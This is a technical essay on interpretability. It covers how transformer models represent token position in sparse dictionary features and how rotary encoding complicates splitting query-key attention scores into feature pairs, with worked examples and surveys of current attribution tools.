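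Vision transformers allow a more direct comparison of the two encodings. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. In the main model with learned position embeddings, 20 of 3,840 dictionary features responded to particular rows or columns. A simple classifier could read a patch's exact position from the residual stream 99.7% of the time. Deleting the 20 features reduced this to 22.9%, while deleting 20 random features reduced it only to 99.1%. Moving the position features between patches of the same image cut object recognition accuracy by 24 to 31 points, which shows that the models used them.

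They found no comparable features in the rotary models. However, the dictionaries were less faithful there, and replacing the vectors with their reconstructions was enough to distort the spatial structure, which weakens the evidence that such features are absent. Vision transformers also have no causal mask. The rotary ones derived absolute position mainly from the edge of the image, and the classifier predicted rows and columns much less accurately in the interior. A language model can infer position from its causal mask, a start marker and punctuation, which may be why Gemma's dictionaries contain position features and these do not.

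Even with learned embeddings, the dictionary missed some position information. When Mannes and colleagues deleted the position features but added the dictionary's reconstruction error back, the classifier recovered to between 57% and 93%. In a feature-based attribution, the missed information would end up in the error term.

### Measuring how positional a feature is

A reader's comment on the bilinear-dictionary post proposed a simple check: compute how much of the variance in each feature's activity position explains. For a feature with activity $f$ at position $i$, the share is

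$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator is the variance, across positions, of the feature's average activity at each position. If every feature's share is near 0% or near 100%, the dictionary seems to have separated position from content.

A low share can be misleading for features that are rarely active. Suppose texts are 100 tokens long and "the" makes up 5% of the tokens at every position. The table gives the shares for three features, each of which is either fully on or off.

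| Feature is active on | Explained by position | Explained by the token | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| any token in the first ten positions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "the" at any position | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "the" in the first ten positions | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |

The third feature fires only in the first ten positions, but position explains less than 5% of its variance. An analyst who looked only at this number might classify it as a content feature. Computing the share explained by the token, and the remainder due to the interaction between token and position, shows that the feature depends on both.

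The result also depends on what counts as position. A feature for the starts of sentences would have a share near zero for absolute position, since sentences start throughout a text, but a high share for the distance from the last full stop. The rank correlation that Sun and colleagues used detects activity that rises or falls steadily with distance, so it would miss a feature that fires only in the middle of a text. Their cutoff of 0.4 is also low, because a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variance in ranks. As with attention scores, the correlation between position and content in ordinary text can distort the result. For example, a feature for titles would seem partly positional because titles come first.

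### One variable, many features

Position features in GPT-2 and Gemma both divide up smooth variables, but differently. Gemma's dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one covering the high values of a variable and the other the low values. At GPT-2's input, about 50 features together cover 128 positions.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a theory that could explain the difference. Feature activations can't be negative, so each feature represents points in only one direction from the dictionary's constant bias. A variable that lies along a straight line needs at most two features, one for each direction, and only one if it stays at its minimum more than half the time. On a circle, every point lies in a different direction from the centre, so a large enough dictionary could give each position its own feature. How finely the dictionary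 divides the circle depends on how much error is acceptable. The theory covers only a standard kind of dictionary, but it fits the two-layer model's queries and keys, where 256 features gave almost every position its own feature.

Dividing a curve this way hides its shape. The labels "positions 30 to 45" and "positions 40 to 60" are accurate, but they do not show that the two features are neighbours on the helix. Some previous-token heads rely on the helix's geometry.

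Other features mix position with meaning. In Gemma, a layer-5 feature for sentence beginnings also responds strongly to topic sentences. Features that correlate with the distance from the last full stop usually also correlate with the distance from the last newline. Sun and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may have learned blends of the model's directions, since features that are active so often can combine in many ways to give the same reconstruction.

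Automatic labelling makes position features harder to recognise. The usual method collects the texts where a feature fires most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common, which favours shared words and topics. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires at the beginnings of texts, most often on tokens such as "In", "M", "#" and "package". The entropy of its tokens is 6.32 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 80 tokens, so a list of them does not reveal its role. The paper classes the feature as positional because it fires on widely varying tokens within a narrow range of positions.

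*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change which keys a token's query matches, or how much attention the token's own key attracts, without corresponding to any recognisable word. The paper therefore calculates from the weights how each feature shifts a head's queries and keys. This could reveal that a feature labelled "miscellaneous capitalised words" affects where a previous-token head attends.

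### Whether to keep position in the dictionary

The comment that proposed the variance check also recommended handling position separately. Its author expected position to be harder to interpret once turned into features, even if the dictionary separated it perfectly. In GPT-2, an analyst could subtract the average vector at each position, as Song and Zhong did, and train the dictionary on the remainder. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) already handles the current token's identity separately, because residual vectors closely resemble those the model produces for that token alone. Subtracting position would keep the helix intact as a table of vectors and free the features that GPT-2's dictionary now uses to represent pieces of it.

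For queries and keys, the comment suggested running a model twice on the same text with different position offsets and training an encoding to predict one run from the other. The encoding would keep only what the two runs share, and a separate term in the attention score would supply relative position. Shifting every position by the same amount changes almost nothing in a rotary model, so this method would remove little from the dictionary, but the separate term would still be necessary.

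The argument for leaving position in the dictionary is strongest in later layers. Gemma computes where each paragraph begins from the text, so its paragraph feature does not correspond to a fixed vector for position 40 or position 400 that an analyst could subtract. Position features also allow experiments like that of Mannes and colleagues, who could move a patch's position features to another patch and measure the effect on recognition. Sun and colleagues object to training penalties that suppress dense features, because the penalties would also remove real position signals.

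An analyst could combine the two approaches by treating the position vectors that GPT-2 adds at the input as a known table and leaving the dictionary to represent any position information that the model computes. A rotary model has no such table to remove.

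## Splitting a query–key score into feature pairs without losing position

A sparse dictionary describes one residual vector at a time, but an attention score depends on two, one for the query token and one for the key token. Kamath and colleagues' QK attribution therefore uses pairs of features, one from each token. In ordinary attention each pair has a fixed weight, but under rotary encoding the weight changes with the offset between the two tokens.

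### Multiplying out the score

A dictionary writes the residual vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + c + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at that position, $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $c$ is the dictionary's constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Putting this sum in place of both vectors in $x_i^\top M x_j$ gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i) f_b(j)\, d_a^\top M d_b + \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a^\top M c + \sum_b f_b(j)\, c^\top M d_b + c^\top M c + \text{error terms}$$

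The error terms are the products that contain $\varepsilon_i$, $\varepsilon_j$ or both. If each token has 100 active features, the sum has 10,000 feature pairs and 404 other terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and show each pair's feature labels side by side.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair stand out in the heads responsible: a "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the query side matches its counterpart on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak, so the heads add up two separate matches. The query-side bias also combines with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads attend more to names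 whatever the query is.

The "token after 'Mary'" feature adds word order to the list, and other features can add sounds. In a later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, such a list includes a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, which helps explain why a head at "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream".

### Which heads matter, and whether the pairs do

A list of pairs is worth reading only for heads that affect the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues find these with head loadings. Suppose that feature $s$ on an earlier token contributes to feature $t$ on a later one. The part that head $h$ carries is

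$$f_s f_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, a^h$$

where $a^h$ is the head's attention weight from the later token to the earlier one.

The formula requires the two features to be in adjacent layers. Across ten layers of 32 heads, a signal could take more than a quadrillion routes, counting those that skip some layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. With this setup, effects through the per-token networks are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt being studied. They also tried dictionaries for the attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph.

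The loadings can matter as much as the features. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of heads to detect agreement and another to detect disagreement. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

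They tested the "Aunt Sally" example in a similar way. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" from the keys in 3% to 10% of the model's heads and left the rest of the computation alone. The model stopped answering "Sally" and offered common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise make up for the loss.

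These experiments give good evidence that the listed content matches affect attention, but they do not test position, because none of them changes the offset between two tokens. Kamath and colleagues also left position out of their account of how heads copy "Aunt" to "Sally", although they expected it to matter if the text contained several titles. They described the method for ordinary attention, but they think the basic approach extends to all the common attention designs they know of. Extending it to rotary encoding takes one line of algebra.

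### A curve for each pair of features

Let $R(p)$ be the rotation that RoPE applies at position $p$. The query is $R(i) W_Q x_i$ and the key is $R(j) W_K x_j$, so their dot product contains $R(i)^\top R(j)$, which equals $R(j - i)$, or $R(-\Delta)$. Expanding both residual vectors as before gives each feature pair the weight

$$w_{ab}(\Delta) = d_a^\top W_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\, W_K\, d_b$$

and the pair contributes $f_a(i) f_b(j)\, w_{ab}(\Delta)$ to the score. The bias and error terms acquire the same rotation. The terms still add up exactly to the score.

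With rotation, how strongly a head matches two features depends on the distance between their tokens, so the analyst needs a curve rather than a single number. If $q = W_Q d_a$ and $k = W_K d_b$, the curve is a sum of one cosine and one sine term for each rotating pair of dimensions. A head with 128 rotating dimensions has 64 such pairs, so 128 coefficients determine the curve.

The features determine the position of the peak as well as its height. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the angles of the unrotated query and key, which depend on content. Two feature pairs in the same head can therefore peak at different offsets.

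PoPE is a proposed alternative to RoPE in which content sets only the lengths, while position and a learned constant set the angles. On a task that requires finding the character a given number of places from another character, a model with RoPE reached 11% accuracy and one with PoPE reached 95%. PoPE would make each frequency's positional preference easier to read, but it would break QK attribution because it passes every coordinate of the query and key through a nonlinear function, so the effects of two features on a query no longer add.

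Training can make the scores of different feature pairs vary differently with distance, at least in a toy model. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained one rotary head on texts of 16 tokens. Three feature pairs had to match equally well at any distance $\Delta$, and a fourth had a target weight proportional to $\cos(0.398\,\Delta)$. The model put the fourth pair's features in the dimensions that rotate at 0.398 radians per token, and the others in slower ones.

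They also looked at the singular vectors of the unrotated QK matrix, which are its matched query and key directions. These lined up with all four feature pairs. So the unrotated matrix can show which features a head matches even when it doesn't show the preferred offset. But this case was favourable, because the cosine peaks at offset 0, where the unrotated matrix applies. A feature pair weighted by $\sin\Delta$ would have zero weight there.

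### Two aunts in one sentence

Suppose a rotary model reads "Aunt Rose and then Aunt Sally", with one token per word. From "Sally", the two titles are at offsets 1 and 5. A head at "Sally" matches "first name" with "title preceding name", and the title feature is equally active on both. The activations of the two features multiply to 3, and the weight of the pair is

$$w(\Delta) = 0.5 + \cos(\Delta - 1)$$

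The cosine is the previous-token construction from *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, and the 0.5 comes from dimensions that do not rotate.

Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, has the components for such a head because only half of each head's dimensions rotate. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) compares the average query and key in each rotating pair of dimensions. In the heads that use the fastest pair most, the angle between the two averages is close to the 1 radian that the pair turns per token, so the pair's contribution to the score peaks one token back.

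The nearer "Aunt" scores $3 \times 1.5 = 4.50$, and the farther one scores $3 \times (0.5 + \cos 4) = -0.46$. If these were the only two keys, the softmax would give them 99.3% and 0.7% of the attention. The unrotated QK matrix gives both a score of 3.12, which would predict an even split.

Including the rotation gives the right scores, but both lists have the same entry, "first name" with "title preceding name". Someone who reads only the list for the nearer title will see a score of 4.50 and two sensible labels, but can't tell from them that the same title four tokens earlier would have scored nearly 5 points less.

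### How much of the score is due to position

An analyst can divide the 4.50 into a part due to the match and a part due to the offset by subtracting the score that the same features would have at a baseline offset. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Part of the 4.50 due to position |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation (offset 0) | 3.12 | 1.38 |
| Mean of offsets 1 and 5 | 2.02 | 2.48 |
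| Mean of offsets 1 to 5 | 1.19 | 3.31 |
| Mean over a very long text | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Mean if 90% of titles are at offset 1 and 10% at offset 5 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

Each of these baselines is reasonable. The mean of offsets 1 and 5 compares the two titles in the sentence. The mean of offsets 1 to 5 weights all five positions equally, although some rarely hold a title. The last row follows ordinary usage, in which a title usually comes right before the name. It attributes very little to position because the feature is already expected at offset 1.

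Choosing a baseline would matter much less if position were added to content. In ALiBi, a different baseline changes the positional part of every key's score by the same amount, which the softmax ignores. Under rotary encoding, key $j$ has a positional part of

$$f_j\,\big(w(\Delta_j) - w_0\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the product of the activations and $w_0$ is the baseline weight. Raising $w_0$ by 1 lowers this part by $f_j$, which differs between keys. The two titles in the example happen to have the same $f_j$, so the difference between their positional parts is 4.96 with every baseline.

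Now suppose that the title feature is weaker on the farther "Aunt", so that the activations there multiply to 1. Its score becomes −0.15, and the nearer title leads by 4.65. There are two ways to get from the farther key to the nearer one:

| Order of changes | Due to position | Due to content |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the feature, then move it closer | 4.96 | −0.31 |
| Move it closer, then strengthen the feature | 1.65 | 3.00 |

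Even the sign of the content effect depends on the order. At offset 5 the weight is negative, so a stronger title feature lowers the score, but at offset 1 it raises it. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, assigns about 3.3 to position and about 1.3 to content. This way of dividing the difference is a convention, and the averages don't show the change of sign.

The same problem is well known in statistics. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, compare methods that break a function into separate effects and interactions. For the product of $f$ and $w$, with baselines $f_0$ and $w_0$, one of these methods gives

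$$fw = f_0 w_0 + \underbrace{f_0(w - w_0)}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{w_0(f - f_0)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(f - f_0)(w - w_0)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

If the baseline is an inactive feature, $f_0$ is 0 and position has no effect of its own. The last column of the first table is then entirely interaction. This makes sense for the example, because the offset determines how much a title counts and has no effect where there is no title.

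Fixing a probability distribution over offsets and activations would determine the baseline. If offsets and activations were also independent, which they are not in real text, the variance of the score would divide uniquely into the three effects. More generally, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method for assigning credit to features relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline along with the result.

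A better solution is to report the curve $f_a f_b\, w_{ab}(\Delta)$, with the offsets of the actual keys marked on it. For the two aunts, the curve is:

| Offset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.50 | 3.12 | 0.25 | −1.47 | −0.46 | 2.35 | 4.38 |

These values need no baseline, and unlike any of the shares, they show that this head singles out the nearest title only when no other title is about seven tokens back. If the farther title were at offset 7, it would score almost as much as the nearer one, and the attention would split 53% to 47%.

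The curve describes what the head would do if the two tokens kept their features and only their distance changed. An analyst can check it by rotating stored queries and keys to new positions. Some points on a curve may describe combinations that never occur, such as offset 0, where a single token would have to be both a title and a first name.

Printing 10,000 curves for every score would be impractical. The analyst could sort them by how much they vary over the offsets where keys are present, then plot the most variable ones and the sum of the rest. Sorting by the score at a single key, as in the ordinary list, would favour large but nearly flat terms.

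### Position in the bias terms

In many heads, most of the positional preference comes from the nearly constant part of the queries and keys rather than from a pair of named features. The decomposition can place this part in the dictionary's bias, in features active on nearly every token, or in the head's own biases.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write out the score for rotary models whose heads have their own biases, such as Pythia. One of its four terms is

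$$b_Q^\top R(-\Delta)\, b_K$$

where $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the head's query and key biases. This term depends only on the offset. The dictionary's bias gives a similar term, $c^\top W_Q^\top R(-\Delta) W_K\, c$. A pure previous-token head could have nearly all of its preference in these two terms, and its list would then explain the attention by "bias" paired with "bias".

In a model without rotary encoding, the bias–bias term cancels in the softmax, and so does any term that pairs a query feature with the key bias. In a rotary model, both kinds of term vary with the offset, so dropping them could remove what makes the head attend one token back. Terms that pair a query feature with the key bias are also worth inspecting because they could make a head attend a fixed distance back only from certain tokens.

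But the bias–bias curve cannot replace the curves of the feature pairs. In a typical head that *TriAttention* measured, a curve based on the average query and key left much of the variation in the scores unexplained.

The division of the constant part between the bias and the features is partly arbitrary. If a feature has an activation of 2 on every token, a dictionary could drop it and add twice its direction to the bias without changing any reconstruction. Part of every score would then be attributed to the bias instead of the feature. To avoid this, the analyst can compute one curve from the average query and key, and use features only to explain how a particular query or key differs from the average.

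Size is also a poor guide to the importance of these terms. In one head of Phi-1, Jonasson found a slow rotating pair that contributes about −35 to the score at offset 0, or −4.4 after division by the square root of the head's dimension. Leaving this pair out would raise the scores of all keys within about 50 tokens by almost the same amount, so the attention among them would barely change. The pair matters farther back, where the faster pairs realign at certain distances and the slow pair keeps the scores low enough that those keys get almost no attention.

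The same slow pair also creates attention sinks. The keys of the end-of-text marker and the first line break point the same way as the average query, unlike those of more than 800 other tokens, so the pair raises the scores of these two tokens and lowers the scores of the others. An average over all keys would hide the two exceptions, but a feature active on them could show why they attract attention.

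### Normalisation and reconstruction error

The expansion assumes that the query and key are linear in the residual vectors, but most models normalise each vector first. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation before they compute the terms. If the analyst fixes each vector's normalisation denominator at its actual value, the terms again add up to the score, but they do not predict what would happen if a feature were absent.

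For example, suppose a vector has two perpendicular parts with lengths 4 and 3. Its total length is 5, so normalising it to length 1 shrinks the parts to 0.8 and 0.6. Without the larger part, the smaller one would have length 1 after normalisation, and every term that contains it would be two thirds larger. A feature with no direct influence on a head can thus weaken all the matches on its token. Each key also has its own denominator, so two tokens with equally active features can have different scores at the same offset.

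Dictionary errors compound because the score is a product. If the features and bias account for 80% of what a head reads from the query and 80% of what it reads from the key, they account for only 64% of the score. The remaining 36% involves error in the query, the key or both. Under rotary encoding, these error terms also vary with offset, so a head may attend more strongly at a certain offset because of something the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Plotting the combined error term against the offset would at least reveal this. Errors also limited Kamath and colleagues' account of a multiple-choice question. They showed that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on "1945", but error terms hid much of how the model had computed that feature.

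Using a few chosen directions instead of a dictionary also leaves a remainder. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the queries of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct into a part for the order of items in a prompt, a part for the identity of the words, and an unexplained remainder. The score is linear in the query, so it splits into the same three parts. But if the spaces for order and identity overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever one the analyst removes first. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer dimensions, usually two or three, compared with nine or ten for identity. Their result therefore depends on this choice, as the division between position and content did in the example of the two aunts.

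### Competition between keys

Even a perfect account of one score does not explain an attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other keys. In "Aunt Rose and then Aunt Sally", suppose the four tokens other than the titles have a score of 0. The nearer "Aunt", with a score of 4.50, then gets 95% of the attention. If the text also has a start marker with a score of 6, that share falls to 18%, even though the list of terms for "Aunt" is the same.

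Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute the terms for every key, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the negative terms that matter, so they have to look for them by hand.

One partial solution is to decompose a difference between scores. In their study of singular vectors, Franco and colleagues use relative attention, which is a key's score minus the mean score of all other keys. Relative attention is always positive for a key that gets more than an equal share of the attention. It is still linear in the keys, so it splits into features the same way a single score does. In a rotary model, the analyst has to rotate each key by its own offset before averaging.

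The mean can hide a single strong competitor. When the start marker joins the sentence, the relative attention of the nearer "Aunt" falls only from 4.59 to 3.58, while its attention weight falls from 95% to 18%. Subtracting the strongest competitor's score instead of the mean gives −1.5, which shows that the competitor scores higher. To explain why "Sally" attends to one "Aunt" and not the other, it is most informative to compare the scores of the two "Aunt" tokens. The entire 4.96-point difference comes from one feature pair at two points on its curve.

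The circuit-tracing method of Franco and colleagues works directly with the attention weight. It removes parts of the residual vectors one at a time, recalculating the softmax over the whole row, until the weight on the chosen key falls below a threshold. This accounts for competition between keys, but it identifies only the parts that the weight depends on at the tokens' current positions. An analyst would have to repeat the search at other offsets to learn whether the same features still attract attention there.

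## What current attribution tools do with position

Several tools automate parts of this analysis, but few try to explain the role of position. Some take the model's attention pattern as given and describe only the information that moves along it. Others train a replacement for the attention layer, with its own queries and keys. A few split the model's own attention scores into components, and these tools come closest to showing how position affects the scores.

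### Taking the attention pattern as given

The transcoder in an ordinary attribution graph processes each token separately. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, extend the idea to attention with the multi-token transcoder. Each of its features has an activation $f(j)$ at every token $j$ and a fixed set of weights $c^h$ over the heads $h$ of one layer. The feature's strength at token $i$ is

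$$g(i) = c^0 f(i) + \sum_h c^h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij} f(j)$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ had in the original model. The first term keeps the activation at the same token, and the second moves it between tokens. A decoder then turns $g(i)$ into a vector in the residual stream.

The original attention weights already include the effects of rotation, causal mask and softmax, so the transcoder can use a previous-token head without modelling any of them. An analyst can see which heads carry a feature active on "cat" to "sat". But the transcoder doesn't show why those heads attend one token back. Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the formation of attention patterns the main remaining problem.

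Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer transformer. One cluster of features with similar head weights seemed to identify where the current token stands in its sentence or clause. Another common type of feature had a positive weight on the current token and a negative weight on the previous one. With weights of 1 and −1, for example, activations of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0 over five tokens give outputs of 0, 0, 2, 0 and −2, which mark where the active stretch begins and just after it ends. Jermyn and colleagues compare these features to edge detectors in image models, but don't know what behaviour they support.

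When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. This suggests that many behaviours are spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. An explanation of one previous-token head may therefore cover only part of what the model does with the previous token.

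Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse, then builds attribution graphs for the original and the sparse model. Accounting for 90% of the effect behind an average edge takes 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original.

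This makes it much easier to find the tokens and heads behind an edge. It doesn't explain why a head attends to those tokens, and the results apply to the retrained model rather than the original. That difference could matter for position in particular. GPT-2 probably gets the order of nearby tokens partly from early heads with broad attention, and training that penalises broad attention could force the model to track order in another way.

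### Training a replacement for the attention layer

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. In their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), each head writes in a single direction of the residual stream, and only a few heads are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 in a layer, with 128 active per token.

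Groups of Lorsa heads share their query and key weights, so a layer has far fewer attention patterns than heads, with 96 patterns per layer in Pythia-160M and 256 in Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. apply the original model's rotation to these shared queries and keys, so Lorsa heads can learn to attend more strongly at particular offsets.

The documentation for OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)* code strongly recommends copying the position settings from the target model, because wrong settings make the attention patterns harder to learn. The example settings for Qwen3-1.7B use a rotation base of 1,000,000, which makes the slowest pair of dimensions turn by about a millionth of a radian per token. The software's default base of 10,000 would make that pair turn almost a hundred times too fast. The documentation's formula for the attention pattern omits the rotation, although the software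 includes it. Anyone who computed feature-pair weights from the formula alone would get the weights at offset 0.

Even with the correct rotation, a Lorsa head may attend to different tokens from the original head, because training compares only the outputs of the two layers, not their attention patterns. In "Aunt Rose and then Aunt Sally", the two titles carry similar information, so a Lorsa head could produce nearly the right output by attending to either one. Training would do little to make it favor the nearer title, as the original head does.

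He and colleagues tested how much Lorsa benefits from learning its own query and key weights. When they kept the original weights fixed, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. With trainable weights, the figure was 11.2% or 11.3%, depending on the initialisation. Training therefore adds something that the original weights lack. This improves the reconstruction slightly, but it means that Lorsa's offset preferences are not direct evidence about the original model's.

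Lorsa also splits up previous-token heads, because each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, while an ordinary previous-token head can copy information about any word. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found one head for "previous token is 'can' or 'could'" and another for "previous token is 'make'". Read one at a time, such labels look like separate rules about words, but several could come from the same preference for offset 1. Computing one positional kernel for each group of heads that share queries and keys would reveal that preference.

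Reconstruction became much worse when He and colleagues gave the shared queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads have. They suggest that a head may need to match many features, as when an induction head matches "previous token is X" for many possible words X. In rotary models, position could be another reason, since a sharp attention peak at one offset needs several rotating pairs of dimensions. Their experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

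He and colleagues find the features that matter to a Lorsa head by removing one feature from the queries or the keys, recomputing the attention pattern, and measuring how much it changed. This test accounts for the rotation and for competition between keys. But if a previous-token head relies on its biases, removing any single feature would change the pattern little, and the head would appear to have no important features.

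*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool that combines Lorsa with transcoders for the per-token networks. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, calls this combination a complete replacement model. The tool draws attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own nodes. For each attention node, it lists the features that contribute most to that node's queries and keys, individually and in pairs.

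Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents these lists as explaining why a Lorsa feature attends from one position to another. The explanation is incomplete for position, because the paper's description of the lists mentions no separate entry for the offset between the two positions. Word order can appear in a list only if an earlier layer has written it as a feature, such as "last token was Aunt".

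He et al. had already recovered a complete induction circuit from a two-layer transformer with this approach. Their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed into the queries or keys of later Lorsa heads failed. This limits the study of previous-token heads, because induction depends on such connections.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct the attention pattern. Their method, QK diagonalization, trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and lets each query feature interact only with its matching key feature. The sum of these interactions should reproduce the head's attention pattern, so training compares the reconstructed pattern directly with the actual one, unlike Lorsa's training.

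They could not reproduce the patterns accurately with a single number for each feature while keeping few features active. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the result, however many they trained.

Position may have contributed to the difficulty. One pair of such features can't implement a previous-token head if activations are never negative. The second token's query would have to score the first token above the second, and the third token's query would have to score the second above the first. But each key has only one activation, so every query with a positive activation ranks the keys in the same order. The method therefore needs many pairs, such as one for each short range of positions. Jermyn and colleagues moved on to features with several numbers on each side, which could represent a rotation more compactly.

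### Breaking up the model's own scores

Tools that work with the original queries and keys avoid the problem of a replacement that attends differently, but they still have to include the rotary encoding. The post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* multiplies dictionary directions by the query and key weights of a Gemma 2 layer, and notes that the calculation ignores this encoding. Such a table gives each feature pair's weight at offset 0, so it would treat the two titles in the "Aunt Sally" example as equally good matches.

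Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe HeadVis, a browser for attention heads that computes the feature-pair lists of Kamath and colleagues for any query and key. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features. HeadVis also displays a head's attention on many texts, which helps an analyst notice regular offsets that a single list would not show.

Luger and colleagues examined an early head that attends to the previous token in two situations. Claude's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". In addition, the head attends from one line break to an earlier one. The three behaviours formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs.

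In the example about years, the feature lists pair "current token is 1" on the key side with a feature for the three digits on the query side. As in the example of the two aunts, these labels don't show whether the "1" has to come immediately before the digits.

When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 in the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature lists had shown this limit. If a list of examples can fail to show a limit on content, it can just as easily fail to show a limit on distance, which the list does not label.

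HeadVis is better at finding information that earlier layers have written. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The list of features included one for Zambia on the "a". Luger and colleagues traced this feature to an earlier head, which had copied it from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The same procedure would work for a computed position feature, such as one for the beginning of a paragraph, because that feature would also appear on a token whose text doesn't indicate it.

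The tool can also search for features that a head's query or key weights map close together. For the year behaviour, the features with the strongest weights were all about years. In a head that uses position features, this search could show that the head maps "positions 30 to 45" close to "positions 40 to 60".

The public version of HeadVis contains the browser but not the server that computes feature lists for new text. Users have to supply their own server, and for a rotary model it must apply the rotation at the actual offset, or the lists will contain the same error as the Gemma 2 tables. Luger and colleagues provide a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B but do not describe a separate term for position.

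### Rotating the tokens first

The circuit-tracing method of Franco and colleagues, ACC++, needs no dictionary. It uses the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

ACC++ splits the output of every earlier component along these directions. Franco and colleagues call one component's contribution along one direction a signal. The method removes these signals, most important first, to bring an attention weight below its threshold.

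An earlier version of the method used a different QK matrix for every offset in rotary models. ACC++ rotates the two token vectors before multiplying them by $M$, so it uses one matrix per head. The result equals the model's score as long as the query and key weights have full rank, which they do in the models Franco and colleagues studied.

The total score still depends only on the offset, but its parts now depend on absolute position. Take a pair that turns 1 radian per token, with a query and a key that are both (1, 0) before rotation. The score is

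$$\cos(i - j) = \cos i \cos j + \sin i \sin j$$

If the head's singular directions lie along the two axes of the plane, each product on the right is the contribution of one direction. For a key one token back, the contributions are:

| Query position | Key position | First direction | Second direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

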